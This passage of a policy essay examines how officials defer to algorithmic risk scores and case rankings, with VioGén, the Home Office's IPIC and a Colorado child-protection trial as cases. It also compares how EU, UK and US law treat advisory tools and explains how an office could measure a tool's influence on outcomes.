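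Officials may also learn less from their mistakes in triage. If a judge releases someone who is soon arrested again, that person may be back in court within weeks and the local newspaper may report it, but when a prosecutor never opens a complaint that would have led to a conviction, the mistake usually goes unnoticed. Judges in Virginia may have used the scores less because they learned from experience when to doubt the advice, though the study does not establish this. Staff who work from a triage list have fewer chances to learn this.

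Advice can also reach a judge indirectly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, which found that judges claimed to weigh many factors when they set bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, which they were also free to ignore. If a triage score affects how a prosecutor prepares a case or what bail the prosecutor requests, the judge may follow the prosecutor without knowing about the score. An experiment that gives or withholds a printout in the courtroom would not detect this earlier influence.

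These differences are reasons to be cautious about using bail research to predict the effects of triage, but they do not prove that triage tools have more influence. Officials who screen cases may override recommendations often, and how often they do so has to be studied separately. An office can also ignore its scores altogether, as prosecutors in Washington, D.C., apparently did in felony cases.

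## Do officials who screen cases treat a recommendation as the default?

Spanish police officers appear to treat a recommendation as the default. In about 95 per cent of cases, they keep the risk level that their domestic violence software computes, and that level determines how much protection a woman gets. Child-protection workers in a Colorado county did not treat their software's risk score as a default. They looked at the score for most families, but it barely changed how often they investigated children with high scores. Immigration enforcement staff in the UK work from a list of recommended actions, and it is unclear how often they reject one.

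All three tools sort people or cases for attention, so they resemble a prosecutor's triage list more closely than a bail score does.

### How VioGén sets a level of protection

Spain's Interior Ministry built the VioGén software to predict whether a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Lillo and González-Álvarez describe it as a complement to the police protocol for monitoring these cases. Police have used it since 2007, and by 2018 close to 30,000 officers and other officials had access, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

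When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a questionnaire. The software weights each answer, adds up the weights and converts the total score into a risk level. Euronews (2024) reports that the score is based on 35 factors. The version that outside auditors examined had five levels, from no appreciable risk to extreme. Officers could raise the level but not lower it.

The protection depends on the risk level. At the lower levels it is mostly advice and phone contact, while at the extreme level the police are supposed to guard the woman permanently. Morondo Taramundi, a legal scholar at the University of Deusto, calls the system semi-automated and says the police use it both to determine the risk and to assign the matching measures. An officer who leaves the software's risk level unchanged therefore also determines what protection the woman receives.

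The 95 per cent figure comes from *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, in which Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, summarises its audit. Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit several times since 2018, but the ministry never acted on the offer. Eticas then audited the system from outside, with a foundation that supports survivors of abuse. The full report, *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022), describes the method as reverse engineering. The figure applies to the version in use before the ministry moved to VioGén 2 in 2025.

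### What 95 per cent agreement can mean

How often officers keep the computed level isn't enough to establish Eticas's conclusion that Spain was leaving the decision to an algorithm. An officer who keeps the level may be deferring to the software, may have been persuaded by it for good reason, or may have a case so clear that any officer would have picked the same level. In Dane County, the commissioner would have made most of the decisions that matched his bail tool's recommendations even without the tool.

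VioGén's design also raises the agreement rate. Officers could not lower a risk level they thought was too high, so those cases count as agreement. Officers also supply the answers that produce the score. If an officer senses danger and answers the doubtful questions accordingly, the level may rise before there is anything to override. The officer then appears to have accepted the software's assessment, when that assessment partly reflects the officer's own judgement.

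Suppose three police forces each asked officers to write down their own level for 100 cases before seeing the software's. All three end up with 95 per cent agreement:

| | Easy cases | Deference | Good tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's own level matched the software's | 95 | 70 | 70 |
| Final level matched the software's | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Officer switched to the software's level | 0 | 25 | 25 |
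| Switches that made the level more accurate | 0 | 8 | 22 |

The software does not affect the level in the force with easy cases. In the other two forces, it changes a quarter of the decisions, mostly for the worse in one and for the better in the other. All three forces would have the same final agreement rate, so readers could not tell them apart from that rate alone.

Asking officers for their own risk level first is fairly simple, but it is much harder to find out whether changing it made it more accurate, because protection affects what happens next. If police guard a woman they rated at extreme risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the guard may have worked. A panel of experienced officers could reread a sample of complete files without seeing the software's level, though their judgement would not be perfect either.

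Eticas' summary in the AI Incident Database reports that officers raised the risk level in only 5 per cent of cases, and less often when they felt overworked. An officer's workload does not change the danger to a woman, so if the cases were otherwise similar, some officers must have kept levels that they would have raised on a quieter day, which is what deference would look like. This is the most telling evidence in the audit, but the summary does not give the size of the drop, and the busiest police stations may see different cases. Eticas also acknowledges that its sample of victims and lawyers was not representative.

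### Killings after a low score

Several cases that VioGén rated as low risk have ended in the killing of a woman or her children, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). In one, a man killed two young sisters staying at his home in September 2018. Police had classed their mother's complaint as low risk. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation republished by Malaysia's The Star, describes another killing after a VioGén assessment.

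These cases are terrible, but some would occur even with a good tool. Imagine that police rate 80,000 women as low risk and 1,000 as high risk. Each woman in the low-risk group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed in the next year, and each woman in the high-risk group has a 1 in 250 chance. On average, eight women in the low-risk group and four in the high-risk group would be killed. Two-thirds of the deaths would follow a low rating, even though a woman with a high rating would be 40 times as likely to be killed.

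Officers also could not prevent these deaths by overriding low ratings more often without good reason. Raising 5 per cent of the low ratings would add 4,000 women to a high-risk group of 1,000, and the police would have to spread the same protection over five times as many people. To show that a woman died because an officer deferred to the rating, an inquiry would need to find something in the case that the questionnaire missed and that the officer knew or could have learned.

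The case for VioGén is reasonably strong. A common measure of a risk score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random person who suffers the predicted harm above a random person who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On this measure, AlgorithmWatch judged that VioGén works, and the criminologist Juanjo Medina, who has compared similar tools, called it "among the best things available".

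That makes it sensible for officers to agree with VioGén often, but a tool can be accurate on average and still miss the facts of a particular case. AlgorithmWatch also reports gaps in officers' training, and Eticas found that human oversight of the system was minimal and inconsistent. Eticas warned that if officers have no clear instructions on when to step in, a woman's score may depend on who files her case. She may also be unable to object, as only 35 per cent of the women in Eticas' audit knew their score. The Star reports that the government has not released comprehensive data on how well the system works.

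### The Home Office's list of recommended actions

The UK tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), is used for immigration enforcement, where people may face removal from the country, rather than for criminal prosecution. It is relevant here because its output resembles that of a tool for prioritising criminal cases, and because a dispute over secrecy led the Home Office to explain how staff use it.

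That explanation appears in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on a freedom of information request. IPIC applies written rules rather than learning from past cases. The rules include or exclude records that meet certain conditions, and IPIC suggests which immigration action a caseworker could consider next. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the software returns them in priority order. A caseworker then either accepts a recommendation as appropriate or rejects it.

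The Home Office makes a fair case that IPIC's recommendations are only advice. It sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Even after a recommendation is accepted, a caseworker has to enter the action in another system to carry it out. The Home Office says IPIC plays no part in decisions to grant permission to enter or stay, issue removal directions or grant bail.

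The amount of work it takes to accept or reject a recommendation matters a great deal. Campaigners who have studied the user guides say that staff can accept a recommendation with a click but must explain a rejection in writing. The ICO's ruling describes both options but does not settle whether the campaigners are right. Suppose they are, and that accepting takes one minute and rejecting takes four. A caseworker with 40 recommendations would need 40 minutes to accept them all, but 70 minutes to reject a quarter and accept the rest. The extra work would give a tired caseworker a good reason to accept a recommendation despite having doubts about it.

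Asking for explanations is sensible because they could show the Home Office which rules produce bad recommendations. But if staff explain only their rejections, the department learns nothing about the recommendations they accepted without much thought. The department checks its data and rules every year using a random sample, which could reveal a faulty rule but not necessarily a caseworker who accepts every recommendation.

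Being able to reject a recommendation also does not help with cases that IPIC leaves out or places far down the list. In arguing for secrecy, the Home Office told the Commissioner that people who knew the criteria could make sure their cases were "considered extremely low priority" and so effectively evade enforcement. If a low priority can have that effect, the ranking influences who faces enforcement, even though a caseworker reviews every recommendation that leads to a decision. The Commissioner accepted that the Home Office could withhold the details.

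Critics and the Home Office also disagree about what IPIC recommends. Computer Weekly describes a dispute over algorithms that recommend whether migrants should be deported, while the Home Office maintains that IPIC only suggests which case to progress. The Home Office's description of accepting a recommendation goes a little further, because a caseworker who accepts agrees that the case should come next and that a particular action is appropriate. In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner about IPIC and a second tool (*Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, 2025). The complaint concerns the handling of personal data and would not by itself show how often staff reject a recommendation.

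### A score that staff used but did not follow

The best causal evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. It covered 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. The county can't visit every family, so teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They choose about 30 per cent.

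The tool scores each child from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that the authorities will take the child into foster care within two years. That chance is less than 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20. The model is a form of logistic regression with an AUC of 0.76. It relies mainly on the household's earlier contact with child protection and does not use the new allegation.

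The team first heard the full allegation read aloud. A member, usually the supervisor, then looked up the score, and the team talked until everyone agreed on what to do. Managers encouraged staff to look at the score but did not require it. Teams wrote down a score in 73 per cent of the cases where one was available, and some may have looked in other cases without recording it.

Before the trial, staff had worked through examples of when the score should not determine whether a report is investigated. A child with no history would have a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the report clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history would have a high score, but there should be no investigation if the new report does not describe legally defined abuse or neglect.

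Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households to have their scores shown or hidden, and kept each household in the same group if someone reported it again. Showing the scores did not change the overall rate of investigation. Without the tool, teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at much the same rate, and seeing the scores hardly changed this.

But teams did choose different children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6 per cent when it did not. With the score, the children whom teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment. Across the whole trial, hospital admissions involving an injury fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 per 100 children to 13.

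Grimon and Mills think the score helped people who did not follow it by summing up the family's history quickly, which left more time for the new allegation. Teams with the score were more likely to write about siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where there was uncertainty in the notes. A high score also does not always mean that another visit would help, since investigators had already visited 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year. The Zacatecas ranking similarly does not separate cases with a high predicted risk from those that would benefit greatly from attention.

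### What the trial establishes

Because the assignment was random, the trial provides good evidence that advice can change results even when officials do not follow it.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The fall in injury admissions is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about seven fewer admissions per 100 children to none. The main result, a fall of 0.05 standard deviations in an index of six kinds of hospital visit, is just significant. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance, but not the way to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, though the weakest was only marginally significant.

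The trial also can't show exactly what helped. Seeing any number might have reminded the team to consider the family's past, in which case a line on a checklist could have the same effect. One finding counts against that explanation. For 11 per cent of the children in the group with access, the software was temporarily unavailable when staff tried to look up the score, and those children did no better than those whose scores were hidden.

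The trial had no group in which the score alone decided children's cases, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate relies on modelling rather than random assignment. The trial also took place in a single county that was mostly white and wealthier than average.

### What turns advice into a default

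The three tools give staff very different reasons to go along with them:

| | VioGén | IPIC | Colorado child-protection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Risk level with matching protection | Next action to consider, in priority order | Number from 1 to 20 |
| If staff do not object | The level stands | Nothing happens until they accept | Nothing happens until the team decides |
| When they see it | After filling in the questionnaire | As they look for their next task | After hearing the allegation |
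| Explaining disagreement | Unclear | Reportedly required in writing | Nothing to reject |
| Preparation | Gaps in training | User guides | Examples of when not to rely on the score |

The most important difference is probably how much staff still have to decide after seeing the output. A Colorado team that saw a score of 17 still had to decide whether to send an investigator. A Spanish officer received a level that already came with a set of measures, so agreeing took no further thought. IPIC falls between the two, since a caseworker has to respond but can just agree. If the Colorado software had displayed "investigate" next to every score above 15, the teams might have behaved quite differently.

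About three-quarters of the Colorado discussions took less than 15 minutes, but with five people, even a ten-minute discussion used 50 minutes of staff time. A county that replaced the team with one person working from a screen would save most of that time but could lose much of the benefit.

Seeing the score late gives people a chance to form their own view first. The Colorado teams had already heard what the caller was worried about when they saw the score. IPIC is meant to save staff from searching for their next case, so its recommendation will often be the reason they open the file. VioGén gives its risk level after the officer has taken the woman's account, which should help, but the officer has spent that time answering the software's questions and may not have formed a separate view of the danger.

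Fear of blame could lead officials either to keep a recommendation or to change it. A Spanish officer who keeps a low risk level can blame the software if the woman is later killed. An officer might also raise the level to be safe, but Spanish officers seldom do, which suggests that the extra work, trust in the software or a shortage of protection usually outweighs the fear of blame. In Colorado, a unanimous decision spreads responsibility across the team. With IPIC, people wrongly placed low on the list have no reason to complain, so the Home Office will mostly hear about people wrongly placed high.

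Nobody has tested these features separately on the three tools, which also differ in country, task and type of staff. The Colorado trial shows that people can use a score without automatically following it when they have heard the case first, can debate it with colleagues and know what the score leaves out. A prosecutor working alone through a ranked list of 300 files has none of those advantages unless the office provides them.

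## When does the law treat advice as a decision?

Laws on automated decisions protect people mainly when software makes a decision or comes close to making one. Most tools for prioritising and assigning cases only produce advice, so their legal treatment depends on how each law distinguishes advice from a decision. This section applies each law to three tools, regardless of where the real ones are used: a weekly ranked list of open cases, like the one in Zacatecas; an assistant that forecasts the length of trials, like J-AI; and software that assigns cases automatically.

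### What the EU AI Act lists

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Their developers must test them for accuracy, keep records and design them so that a person can oversee them. For software that isn't part of a regulated product, the classification depends on a list of uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this list is exhaustive. Such software is not high-risk unless its developer intends it for a listed use, however much it influences decisions.

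Adding a human decision-maker does not change a tool's purpose, so that alone does not take the tool off the list. A vendor therefore can't escape the rules just by calling the output advisory.

Point 6 of the annex covers law enforcement, which includes police, prosecutors and probation services. It lists five uses:

- assessing the risk that someone will become a victim of crime
- lie detectors and similar tools
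- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, or assessing their personality or past criminal behaviour
- profiling people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes

Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour or their performance at work.

A domestic violence tool like VioGén fits the first use, and the reoffending scores that probation officers use fit the fourth. Ranking open cases is not on the list, so whether a ranking tool is high-risk depends on what goes into the ranking. A model that ranked cases by the defendant's criminal record would probably be high-risk. PROMIS did this with a fixed formula, but the Act would probably not cover it, because the Act excludes software that only applies rules people have written.

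A model that ranked files by their age and recent procedural activity would probably not be covered either. The Zacatecas model relies heavily on such features, but it also uses the assigned prosecutor's record of closing cases. Using that record is arguably profiling, because it evaluates someone's performance at work. However, the Commission describes the profiling use as a way to find suspects or other people of interest, and the assigned prosecutor is neither.

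The *Law Enforcement* page of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk places case management and software that schedules patrol shifts outside point 6. It gives no example of a ranked list of open cases, so a vendor could call such a list case management without clearly contradicting the Commission's examples.

Whether software counts as high-risk depends heavily on whether Annex III lists its use. The annex includes software that sets priorities for sending out police, firefighters or ambulances. In one of the Commission's examples, the software only alerts a call handler that a waiting call may be life-threatening, and the handler decides what to do. Software that ranks a householder's call during a burglary is high-risk, but software that ranks the same householder's report for investigation the next morning may not be. Delay is usually more dangerous during the burglary, but a low score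 on the later report could end the case.

### The exception for court administration

Point 8 covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. Recital 61 in the Act's preamble excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases.

A listing assistant would almost certainly fall outside point 8, because forecasting the length of a trial involves no legal reasoning. The draft guidelines also exclude the bodies that manage courts from the meaning of "judicial authority".

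According to the AI Act Service Desk, software that automatically assigns cases to judges by specialisation, workload or holidays is ancillary. That could change if the software also assessed whether the court has jurisdiction, or whether a single judge or a panel should hear the case.

This treatment is hard to reconcile with the recital's condition. Studies of random assignment show that the choice of judge can change a sentence, which is surely an effect on an individual case. The Commission's answer makes more sense if the condition concerns only legal reasoning. A workload tool gives some defendants a stricter judge than others, but it does not assess their cases or aim for a particular result. The examples do not cover an algorithm like SMaRT, which would choose people by how their cases end.

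Such an algorithm might be high-risk for a different reason. Point 4 of Annex III, on employment, includes software that allocates tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or traits, or that evaluates their performance. A tool that assigned fraud cases to the prosecutors with the best conviction records could be covered. The Act would then regulate it mainly because of its effect on prosecutors as workers, although defendants might have more to lose.

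The Turin proposal is also hard to classify. The Commission accepts that prosecutors can count as a judicial authority if they are independent enough, and Italian prosecutors are independent of the government. Turin's software would suggest which offence the reported facts amount to, and this comes close to applying the law to facts. It could therefore fall under point 8, even though its main purpose is to send each file to the right desk.

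### When a tool's influence counts

The Act considers a tool's influence on decisions only after the tool has matched a listed use. Article 6(3) then lets the developer exempt it if it does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review.
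- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The developer judges whether its own tool is exempt, but the Commission reads the exemptions narrowly. It doesn't count scoring or ranking the material for a decision as a narrow procedural task, or recommending what to do with a particular case as mere preparation. Software that sorts new claims by type can be exempt, but software that recommends whether a court should admit them can't, even if staff review every recommendation. A tool that profiles people can't be exempt, and a developer can't gain an exemption by splitting one influential tool into several harmless-looking parts.

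These arguments would apply well to a prosecutor's ranked list. But ranking cases is not a listed use, so the developer of such a list may never need an exemption.

A developer that claims an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, reports that Parliament and the Council restored it and simplified the information required. Entries for law enforcement systems go in a non-public section of the register.

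### When the rules start

The high-risk duties do not apply to any of these tools yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated.

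Older systems have longer to comply, and those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to the text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A police force that started using a high-risk tool in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to make it comply, unless the developer significantly changed the tool's design before then.

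The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and no final version appears to be public. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A court could still decide that assigning cases is more than ancillary.

### When a score becomes a decision

The Court of Justice has already treated a credit score as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score. The agency gave her only general information and argued that the banks made the decisions.

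Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions: there must be a decision about a person, it must be solely automated, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The dispute was over whether a score counted as a decision when a bank made the final choice.

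In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to agree, carry out or end a contract, as Michalsons reports. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

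The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank probably could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

The ruling gives no exact measure of "strongly". As with VioGén, a high rate of agreement does not prove influence. The banks might have refused the same people anyway.

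A ranked list's influence is also much harder to see in the files it ranks low than in those it favours, although the people with a reason to complain are in the low-ranked group. Suppose an office has 400 files and time for 50, and prosecutors open 48 of the top 50 files and two of the other 350. More than 99 per cent of the low-ranked files stay shut, but 88 per cent would have stayed shut even if the office had picked 50 files at random. Among the top 50, only 4 per cent stay shut, a much larger difference from the 88 per cent expected under random selection.

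Someone challenging a listing assistant would have to show that officers nearly always follow its forecast and that a later trial date significantly affects him or her. A defendant who spends months longer in custody could easily show the effect, but might struggle to trace it to the forecast. Fully automatic assignment involves no official, so the argument would be about whether getting one judge instead of another has a significant effect.

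### Why SCHUFA does not directly cover criminal cases

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the GDPR, applies when police, prosecutors or criminal courts use personal data to investigate or prosecute crime. Article 11 of the directive requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

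Both laws refer to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a court could reasonably read the directive in the same way. But the SCHUFA ruling applies to a prosecutor's list at most by analogy, and there is a decent argument against extending it. The Court wanted to close a gap in legal protection that arose because one company made the score and a bank used it. A prosecutor's office that builds its own ranking can explain both the ranking and what staff did with it.

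A victim whose complaint ranked low would also have to show that the ranking was a decision about her, and not only about the office's workload. This could be difficult because a case score, unlike a credit score, may describe a file rather than a person.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK has replaced its version of these rules. For police, prosecutors and other criminal justice bodies, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds sections 50A to 50D to the Data Protection Act 2018. Under section 50A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The safeguards apply if the decision also has an adverse legal effect, or a similarly significant adverse effect, on the person.

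The Act does not define meaningful involvement in detail. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations that specify when human involvement is or is not meaningful, so they could settle a tool's status without waiting for a court.

When the safeguards apply, the authority must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. It can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement.

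This test works best when an official has to respond to each output. An officer who accepts every forecast without looking at the case is probably not meaningfully involved in setting the trial date. The test is harder to apply to a ranked list. A prosecutor is clearly involved in opening file 50, but nobody has decided anything about file 300. The victim in that case could argue that the software decided to leave the file unopened. The office could reply that the case is still pending and no decision has been made. The minister who told Parliament in 2018 that no computer dismissed fraud reports relied on much the same distinction.

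### "Principal basis" and the Loomis case

The US federal government's test covers more advisory tools. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. The decision or action must have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil liberties or safety. AI can meet this test even if a person oversees it.

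A principal basis need not be the only basis, so a tool can qualify even when an official takes part in the decision. The wording also covers actions, and putting a complaint at the back of a queue is plausibly an action, even if nobody would call it a decision. The FBI's filter for social media posts looks like an even clearer example, since the score alone determines which posts a person reviews.

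The memorandum requires agencies that use high-impact AI to test it before use, assess and monitor its effects, train staff and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal. It binds only federal agencies, not the state courts and local prosecutors who handle most American criminal cases.

Those courts have more often considered advice in sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret, and that the scores described groups rather than him.

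The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to see the scores but limited their use. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report containing the scores must also carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have found the scores classify minority offenders unfairly.

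Chief Justice Roggensack put the distinction more simply in a separate opinion, writing that judges could consider COMPAS but not rely on it. It is unclear how anyone could check whether a judge had done so. The judge in Loomis's case said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted that. But officials can be honestly wrong about how they make decisions, as senior prosecutors in Washington, D.C., were about their own priorities.

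*Loomis* also depends on the judge having a whole case to consider. A warning on a risk report may remind the judge to read the rest of the file, but putting one on a ranked list does nothing for a case whose file nobody opens.

### How the tests treat the three tools

None of these laws clearly covers all three tools:

| Test | Weekly ranked list | Listing assistant | Automatic assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
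| EU AI Act | Probably only if it assesses people | Almost certainly not | Not if based on workload or specialism |
| SCHUFA, by analogy | Possibly, for files nobody opens | Only if officers nearly always follow it | Possibly, if the choice of person matters enough |
| UK "meaningful human involvement" | Unclear for unopened files | Only if officers accept forecasts automatically | Possibly, if the effect is adverse and significant |
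| US federal "principal basis" | Quite likely | Possibly, if the delay is serious | Possibly, if the choice of person matters enough |
| *State v. Loomis* | No, it concerns sentencing | No | No |

The ranked list probably has the strongest effect on what happens to a case, but it clearly fits only the American memorandum, which would not bind a local prosecutor. Automatic assignment, by contrast, is the most fully automated of the three, but a fair lottery or workload rule gives every defendant the same chance of getting a strict judge.

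### No decision to appeal

A low rank can have the same effect as a refusal to prosecute, but the person affected usually has far fewer rights. A defendant can contest a charge in court. In the EU, the Victims' Rights Directive of 2012 gives victims the right to have a decision not to prosecute reviewed, and to receive enough information to decide whether to request a review. The Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales runs a similar scheme for decisions not to charge or to stop a case. American victims generally can't force a prosecution, but they often learn that a prosecutor has declined the case.

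A victim whose complaint is ranked 300th usually receives no notice and no reasons, and has no decision to review. She may assume that an investigation is under way, and the limitation period may have passed by the time she finds out otherwise.

The AI Act does not fill this gap. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk tool's role in a decision that significantly affects them. A victim whose case ranks low may not have this right, because the ranking tool may not be high-risk and the office may not have made a decision.

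Some legal rules do cover inaction. Mexico's Supreme Court has held that victims can ask a judge to review a prosecutor's failure to investigate, as well as formal decisions to close a case. In *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v DSD* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that serious failures in investigating violent crime can breach the victim's human rights. In Europe, defendants have a right to trial within a reasonable time, and in the United States they have a right to a speedy trial.

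These rights matter, but they help late in the process. A victim can't complain until she realises that nobody is working on her case, and the DSD ruling mainly helps after the harm is done. A defendant can object to the total delay, but would find it much harder to object that a particular trial went first.

Telling everyone their rank would be a poor solution. If victims asked for a review of one in 20 of the 55,000 or so old files in Zacatecas, and each review took half an hour, staff would spend about 1,375 hours on reviews that they could have spent on investigations. Ranks can also change every week. And a suspect who learned that a case was near the bottom might feel reassured.

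EU rules on access to official documents offer a better model. If an institution misses the deadline for its final reply, the law treats the silence as a refusal and the applicant can go to court. Criminal law could treat a long enough period without work on a complaint as a refusal to investigate, and set that period to end well before the case expires. The victim would then have a decision to challenge, whether an algorithm, a supervisor's habits or a lost file caused the delay.

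### Regulating purpose or effect

There is a good case for light rules. If the law treated every tool that can affect a case as high-risk, it would cover even a shared court calendar. A small court might then give up a useful workload tool and return to paper lists, which nobody tests for bias or accuracy either. Governments also want rules that police can follow. In January 2026, Cyprus's presidency of the EU Council called for the Commission's guidelines to be "clear, proportionate, and operationally feasible".

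Light rules also make sense for a tool that has little influence. A tool that shares cases evenly between equally qualified judges does not need the same scrutiny as one that predicts who will commit a violent crime.

A list of purposes is a poor way to identify tools with little influence. Software that ranks cases can determine which of them expire, whatever the vendor calls it. In its guidance on exemptions, the Commission has already accepted that a score or ranking is more than procedural, and the AI Act allows it to propose new uses for Annex III through a delegated act. Adding the ranking of criminal complaints would at least make those tools more visible.

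Regulating by effect is difficult because a developer has to classify a system before selling it. The system's effect depends largely on how much of the list the buyer's staff have time to work through, which the developer can't know.

The duties that depend on effect should therefore fall mainly on the office. A fairly simple trigger could be that staff do not expect to reach the bottom of the list before evidence disappears or legal deadlines pass. A court that uses software to share out cases it will hear within weeks would have little extra to do. A prosecutor's office that expects thousands of files to expire would have to publish how it chooses which to work on, and give victims a way to object while there is still time to investigate.

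## How can an office measure and limit a tool's influence?

To find out whether a ranked list changes results, an office needs to know what would have happened to the same cases without it. Evidence can come from cases near the cut-off, a randomised trial, or a period when the software ranks cases but nobody sees the ranking. These methods are better than asking staff, who can misjudge their own habits, or measuring how often staff agree with the list, because high agreement does not prove influence.

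### Comparing cases on either side of the cut-off

If a list stops at rank 300, staff see the file at 300 but not the one at 301, although the two usually have almost the same score. A sudden drop in results at that cut-off is probably due to the list. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023) sets out its three parts: a score, a known cut-off, and a treatment that depends on which side of the cut-off the score falls.

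Suppose an office lists its top 300 cases every week for 50 weeks. It compares the ten cases just above the line with the ten just below, and counts each case only the first time it appears in either group. The numbers here are invented:

| | Ranks 291 to 300 | Ranks 301 to 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases over 50 weeks | 500 | 500 |
| Finished within six months | 290 (58%) | 240 (48%) |

The gap is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. A single week's cases would give a margin of about 44 points, which is too wide to be useful.

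Higher-ranked cases are slightly more likely to finish even without the list. If the finishing rate falls by 1 point for every ten ranks elsewhere in the ranking, that trend explains 1 point of the 10-point gap between the groups, leaving 9. Some cases in the lower group will also make the list in a later week. If 40 per cent of them do, the share of cases ever listed differs by only 60 points between the groups, so the effect of being listed is about 9 / 0.6 = 15 points. This assumes that a later listing helps as much as an early one.

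The method has a serious limitation because, as Grimon and Mills point out, designs like this measure effects only at the cut-off. They don't show the tool's effect on the case at rank 5, which staff might have handled anyway, or the one at rank 5,000, which may matter most.

The comparison can also make a transfer of attention look like a gain. If 265 cases in each group would have finished without the list, then the list led to 25 more finished cases above the line and 25 fewer below it, and the total is 530 either way. *Regression Discontinuity Designs Under Interference* (2024) extends the method to situations where one unit's treatment affects its neighbours. But the analyst has to know which cases compete with each other, and in a single office that could be all of them. The comparison also fails if staff can push a favoured case over the line, for example by logging an extra event.

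Even a lot of data may not show whether a tool changes outcomes. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* to study a system that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate on time. Like a prosecutor's list, the system is advisory. The state recommends that schools look at high-risk pupils first but does not require it. The predictions were good, since nearly 97 per cent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 70 per cent of high-risk ones. The study covered more than 200,000 pupils. Being put in the high-risk group seemed to raise the chance of graduating by 5 per cent, but the plausible range ran from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise.

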